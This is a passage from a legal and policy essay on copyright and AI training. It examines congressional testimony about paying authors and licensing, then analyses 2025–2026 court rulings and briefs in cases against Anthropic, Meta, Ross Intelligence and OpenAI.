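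He didn't show the calculation, and the result is different for a book's author. A 100,000-word book is one ten-millionth of a trillion words. If developers paid $1 billion into a pool and divided it equally by word, the author would receive $100, and two cents would be the payment for twenty words. The author would receive two cents for the whole book only if the pool were $200,000.

The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the pool, and Callison-Burch never gave a figure. Hasbrouck had argued in April that creators should already have received half of the billion dollars that investors had put into OpenAI. A $500 million pool would pay $50 for the book on the same terms. A larger training set would reduce the payment. With ten trillion words and a $1 billion pool, the book would earn $10. The total would also depend on whether developers paid once, every year or for every new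 model.

His estimate also assumes that every word is worth the same. Developers evidently valued books, since they included whole collections of them, and a fund could give an edited book more weight than a comment on a website. Counting each word in a book ten times would raise his estimate from $100 to nearly $1,000 if books made up a small part of the data. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $3,000 a book, but this was to settle claims over pirated copies, not to license the books for training.

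Callison-Burch argued for only one of his assumptions, that payment would be by volume, and his argument has a gap. Even if nobody can trace an output to its sources, a fund could pay a flat amount for each book or base payments on sales or library loans. Collective licences for photocopying, in which one organisation grants permission for many owners and shares out the fees, do not depend on knowing what a reader learned from the copy.

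Callison-Burch was probably right that paying everyone who has posted on the web would be pointless, since finding a Reddit user would cost more than that user was owed. Paying professional authors could still make sense. An author couldn't live on a hundred dollars per book, but that is five thousand times his figure.

### Permission, and a price

The artists at the hearing were not asking for the scheme Callison-Burch criticized. Navarro, the songwriter, opposed a compulsory licence for AI because it would take away his right to refuse. He accepted such licences for satellite radio and cover versions, which benefited him directly, but he thought AI output would supersede his work. He would accept a blanket licence covering many works if he could withdraw from it.

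Irwin, who spoke for composers, wanted "consent, credit, and compensation" and said he would license his own music for training if he were paid. He thought music was easier to track than other arts because songs, recordings and artists already have identifying numbers. When Jerrold Nadler, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked how anyone would determine which works a generative system had used, Irwin replied that he wrote music and was not a technologist. Identifying a song in a catalogue is much easier than measuring its influence on a model, so Irwin did not answer Callison-Burch's objection on this point.

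Sedlik said that a licensing market already existed. Photographers sell "reference licences" to people who want to base a new work on a picture, and stock agencies were selling them to AI companies for training. For years he had offered his own pictures for training. Callison-Burch told Lofgren that there might be a market for images and songs, which companies would enter voluntarily, but he doubted that it would be as easy to run as the system for streaming.

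That market has grown. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers the emerging trends* (2026) cites a March 2026 report in which Britain's Publishers Association expected the number of publishers active in AI licensing to nearly double by the end of the year. Some publishers had signed deals worth millions of pounds, mostly with American technology companies. The association represents the publishers selling these licences, and lists of deals can also include uses other than training. Copyright Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West* includes an agreement between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity that covers displaying Getty's pictures to users.

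Collective licences now cover training as well. The Copyright Clearance Center, which has handled photocopying permissions since 1978, offers a voluntary one, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* argues that such licences solve the problem of scale for AI as they did for photocopying and music. Damle had told Congress that they would not, because training uses many orders of magnitude more works than any similar American scheme had covered. A voluntary licence can cover only the publishers who join it, and most people whose words are on the web have not joined one.

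Issa suggested a way around this in his closing remarks, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said payment for the use of artists' work could still benefit "the copyright industry as a whole", even if nobody could assign a share to each artist. He compared the problem to orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. His idea avoids the two-cent cheque because it doesn't require paying every author, but someone would have to decide which creators received the money.

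The idea has since gained support in Europe. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a think tank discussion paper, proposes a collective payment tied to model training, arguing that individual licences will never cover most of the material. Mistral, a French AI developer that might have to pay such a levy, had already called for a European content levy. Creative Commons also favours a levy, but would put the money into a fund for open information and give creators no individual right to payment.

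### Who could afford the licences

Where developers have to negotiate licences with owners one at a time, the evidence supports Callison-Burch's fear for start-ups. Open Future finds that deals happen mainly between the largest developers and the largest owners. At an event sponsored by the Copyright Alliance, a panellist named Barnett explained that licensing is cheaper in music and images, where a few companies own much of the material (National Press Foundation, *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI*). Ownership of books and other writing is more scattered.

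But he also wrote in his testimony that the cost of computing might already keep universities, government agencies and non-profits from pre-training large models, and he asked Congress for public investment so that a few corporations would not control the technology. Free training data would not remove this cause of concentration. A collective licence with fees based on revenue could also cost a start-up very little, so his argument is much stronger against separate negotiations than against licensing in general.

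An opt-out is cheaper for a small developer than negotiating millions of licences, although the developer still has to read all the competing opt-out signals. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, prefers the EU's opt-out to individual licences for this reason. Biga acknowledges that any rule moves gains from one side to the other, and that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

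### Training on text that is free to use

Developers who could not obtain licences could still train on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Callison-Burch expected the resulting models to be much weaker, and cited Wikipedia's tiny share of a web crawl as evidence. That share is a poor measure of how much freely usable text exists, because government documents, openly licensed research papers and open-source software add a great deal to Wikipedia and old books.

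In June 2025 a group of researchers released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Meta had used similar amounts of computing but had not restricted itself to such text. Public-domain and openly licensed text can therefore produce a competent small model, which is more than Callison-Burch's estimate suggested. The result leaves open whether such text is enough for the most powerful systems, since Llama 2 dated from 2023 and was already well behind the best models of 2025.

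Callison-Burch's "escape velocity" idea is to train a new model only on AI-written text. It came up at the hearing when Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, mentioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that most training would eventually use such data. Kiley compared this to DeepMind's game-playing system, which first studied expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Callison-Burch answered that a model needs examples of language to learn grammar and some grounding in how people discuss the world to learn facts, but that the examples need not come from people. He thought a model trained on AI-written text would probably perform as well as the model that wrote it.

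Kiley's comparison is weaker for facts than for games. The rules of a game determine who won, so a system can discover better moves by playing, but a model that writes a trillion words about history has no similar check on their accuracy. It can pass on what it learned, including its mistakes. It may also pass on copyrighted passages it has memorized, so the new training set might still contain copyrighted text. If the method did work, a payment scheme based on the works in each training set would pay human authors only for the first model, not for later models trained on its output.

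## The argument in court since 2025

Federal judges began to rule on AI training in 2025, almost two years after Callison-Burch spoke to Congress. AI companies argued in these cases, as he had before Congress, that training is transformative and that courts should judge it separately from the output. Three rulings test that claim most directly, and two closely watched cases were still undecided in November 2026.

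### Anthropic's library

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files from both sources in a central library and trained its models on some of them.

On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the training was fair use, calling it "spectacularly" transformative. He also found that scanning the printed books was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained a model on some of them.

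On training, Alsup accepted nearly everything Callison-Burch had argued. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude showed its users copies of their books, so Alsup could consider training without also having to deal with infringing output. But the rest of the ruling made it clear that Callison-Burch had conceded a lot when he told Issa that where the material comes from was "exactly the right question". He never said what should happen if it came from a pirate site. Alsup ruled that the developer is liable for the piracy even though the training is lawful, and he doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Callison-Burch wanted Congress to pass a law declaring training to be fair use, but that law would not have protected Anthropic from the piracy claim it lost.

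Anthropic faced potentially ruinous damages for millions of pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, before lawyers' fees. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

### Schoolchildren and a flood of books

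Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria also ruled for a developer, but with much less sympathy. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerned thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate sites to train its Llama models.

Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, not publishers, usually held the training rights, and that no organisation could license those rights collectively. Only one publisher quoted a price. This supports what Callison-Burch told Congress about the difficulty of getting permission. But Meta gave up on licences only after confirming that a pirate library held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed to it. It decided to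 use the pirated books in spring 2023, around the time Callison-Burch testified.

The authors said that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had cost them licence fees for training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers" because Llama could not produce enough of their text to matter and copyright did not entitle them to a market in training licences. He thought they might have won by arguing market dilution, which means that large amounts of competing AI output reduce sales of human works, even when no output copies a work. They had barely raised this argument and had offered no evidence for it, so Meta won.

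He expected this kind of harm to vary from book to book. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. An ordinary romance or spy novel was more vulnerable than *The Catcher in the Rye*. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

Chhabria's prediction is not binding, because it concerned cases that were not before him. His ruling applied only to the thirteen authors, and he said that it did not make Meta's training lawful. The outcome is also a little odd, because fair use is a defence that the defendant has to prove. He explained that copyright owners may still have to identify the market they think is at risk.

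Chhabria openly disagreed with Alsup about how to treat competition from AI. Alsup had compared training a model to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also lead to "an explosion of competing works". He thought the Copyright Act did not cover that kind of displacement. Callison-Burch had made much the same comparison with his teenage pop star. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison "inapt" because a single person can use a model to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time they would otherwise take. Lance Gooden had made the same point at the hearing in his reply about drones.

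Chhabria is right to reject the comparison to schoolchildren, because harm to a market depends heavily on scale. Alsup's claim that copyright is not concerned with this *kind* of harm is harder to answer, and it does not depend on that comparison.

Chhabria also dismissed as "ridiculous" the argument that ruling against the companies would stop the technology. Callison-Burch had given the Copyright Office a version of this argument as his first reason for treating training as fair use. Meta forecast between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, and Chhabria reasoned that if it needed the books badly enough, it would find a way to pay for them. This is a good answer to Meta but a weaker one to the start-ups Callison-Burch worried about, which have no prospect of such revenue.

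The two judges also differed on piracy. Alsup had treated the downloading as a separate use, but Chhabria thought a court should judge it in light of the training it was for. So it remains unclear whether a developer who pirates books only for training, and keeps no general library, has a defence.

### The factor he left out

*Kadrey* shows that the weakest part of Callison-Burch's testimony is its treatment of market harm, the fourth fair use factor, which he hardly addressed. He treated artists' loss of work as an employment problem, but in Chhabria's view it is close to the main question in deciding fair use. Callison-Burch had therefore raised a serious objection to his own legal conclusion without recognising it as one.

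Defenders of training reasonably answer that copyright does not protect anyone from competition that copies nothing. A novelist who has read a hundred romances may write another and take readers from all hundred authors. If a model's romance copies no protected expression, the authors it displaces lose sales in the same way. Sag, in his brief in the OpenAI litigation, calls market dilution a speculative collective harm and argues that individual rights are a poor fit for it. For example, if a developer had left one romance out of the training data, there would be just as many AI romances, so it is difficult to say that copying that book harmed its author.

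There are two objections to this. The novelist, like the teenage singer, has made no copies that would need a fair use defense. The Supreme Court has also told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so it matters less that one book adds almost nothing.

But large numbers of romances written by a model trained only on licensed or public-domain text would hurt novelists too, and copyright law couldn't prevent that. Authors who rely on dilution should therefore have to show that training on copyrighted books makes a model a stronger competitor. Meta's staff evidently thought books made its models better. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and Meta's expert explained that books are long but consistent, which helps a model handle long stretches of text. This is some evidence for the authors, but it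 is far from showing that anyone bought fewer of their novels.

The U.S. Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. The report does not bind courts. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but saw nothing in the statute that limits the fourth factor to lost sales from copies. It refused to give a blanket answer on training, saying that some uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The Office thought non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the model could not reproduce the works. It thought fair use was unlikely where a developer copied expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material and could reasonably have bought a licence.

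The Office also rejected two arguments that Callison-Burch had made, though it addressed them as general positions. It disagreed that training is non-expressive, because a language model learns how authors choose and arrange words, which is a large part of expression. It also rejected the argument that training is fair because people learn from books too. Fair use does not cover everything a person does in order to learn. For example, a student may not copy a whole library for her own education. People also remember what they read imperfectly, whereas a developer makes exact copies and produces a system that writes far faster than any person. The student example especially weakens the comparison with a teenager, because it applies even if a machine learns exactly as people do.

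### A search tool that wrote nothing

Only one of these disputes has been decided on appeal, and it involved a search engine that generated no text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, built the search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A user typed a question in ordinary English and got back passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy.

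To train the system, Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down its service the next year because of the cost. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the judge found that the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross.

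On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative. Brinsa (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the decision. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross had used them only to train its AI. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but it found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

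This is a problem for Callison-Burch's account of non-expressive use. Ross copied the headnotes to extract information from them, no customer read them, and its system could not write a competing headnote. If copying for training were transformative simply because nobody reads the training data, Ross should have won on the first factor, but the judges looked instead at what the finished product was for.

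They also distinguished the Google Books case, because Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them. Ross, by contrast, hoped to take Westlaw's customers, advertised itself as an alternative and won over some law firms. Ross also did not need the headnotes, since its contractor could have written the questions from the court opinions. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". Language model developers have a better case for necessity than Ross did, because no free collection contains everything they want a model to learn.

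Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Mills reads it as denying fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court described the case much more narrowly, as an ordinary one about a direct competitor. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, sees it as a warning for chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

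The reasoning seems most dangerous for specialised systems. A general chatbot drafts emails, translates and writes code, so its purpose is hard to equate with a novel's. But a model trained on songs to make songs has nearly the same purpose as the songs it was trained on, and it also competes with them.

### The government's brief for OpenAI

The largest case is in Manhattan, where a judicial panel sent a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025. The plaintiffs include The New York Times and the Authors Guild. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Hendrix reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He does not appear to have ruled by early December.

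The federal government has taken OpenAI's side. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, Department of Justice lawyers argue that training on written works is "exceedingly transformative". Much of the brief resembles Callison-Burch's testimony, though it responds to The New York Times. The lawyers write that a model uses articles to learn statistical patterns, including vocabulary, syntax and knowledge, and not to duplicate their expression. Like him, they treat training separately from output. They also share his fear that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and add that the fees would go disproportionately to established news organisations.

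They are more careful than he was and take no position on whether licensing is possible. They say only that having to pay would hamper American companies and help competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. This argument about national policy may persuade Congress, but it has little bearing on whether a particular newspaper has lost readers.

The brief quotes Alsup's "spectacularly so" and Chhabria's description of training as "highly transformative". The second quotation is accurate but partial, because Chhabria also thought that market harm mattered more than purpose and that most unlicensed training was probably illegal. The department also plays down the fourth factor's traditional standing, acknowledging that the Supreme Court once called that factor the most important but pointing out that the Court later stressed the first as well. It takes from the Google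 Books judgment the principle that the more transformative a use is, the less likely it is to substitute for the original. That was true of Google's search tool, but the two sides disagree about whether it is true of a model that generates text.

The Copyright Alliance, in its brief for the plaintiffs, argues that training is not transformative, and that a transformative purpose would not settle the case even if there were one. It relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided on 18 May 2023. Warhol had based a portrait of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed her photographs to magazines. A new style or meaning was not enough when the two pictures served much the same commercial purpose.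 The Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions OpenAI cites. Anyone who makes Callison-Burch's argument now has to address *Warhol*, which was decided the day after he testified.

The two sides also disagree about piracy. The Alliance says that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag argues that a court should consider the source of the books under the fourth factor, not treat it as a distinct use as Alsup did.

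OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs (Esfandiari, 2026, *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*), but the precedents that bind Stein matter more than the number of briefs. He must follow the Google Books decision, which came from the appeals court above his. That court also decided *Texaco*, the photocopying case that the publishers won. The *Ross* decision came from a different appeals court, so he may disregard it. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, Ross had pointed the judges in Philadelphia to the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross. Ross lost later that month.

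Congress has not settled the matter either. The department could cite only the President's recommendations of March 2026, which suggest that Congress consider a framework for collective licensing without saying when developers need a licence. They also propose federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas of people, which is close to what Callison-Burch wanted for voices and faces. On 5 November, Williams (2026) still described the legal question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

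### Lyrics that Anthropic says it did not need

Anthropic is also defending a suit by three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, before Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic responded in April that training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Callison-Burch had left open who is responsible for a model's output when he discussed Snoopy.

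Anthropic also said that it had no particular need for these lyrics. In August the publishers responded that a company with no need for a work has no excuse for copying it, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The same argument could be made against Callison-Burch's testimony. He told Congress that developers could not do without copyrighted works, and also that any one author's contribution was tiny. Both can be true, since a model may need a great deal of text without needing any particular song. But a court decides whether a developer may copy the particular works in the case, and the *Ross* judges were unsympathetic to copying that was merely convenient.

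Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). There appears to have been no fair use ruling on the 499 songs by early December.

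Lee's complaint points to a practical difficulty with judging training apart from output. Alsup could separate them because nobody in his case alleged that Claude had reproduced a book. The music publishers say Claude's output shows why Anthropic copied their lyrics, so Lee has to know what Claude writes before she can decide what the training was for.
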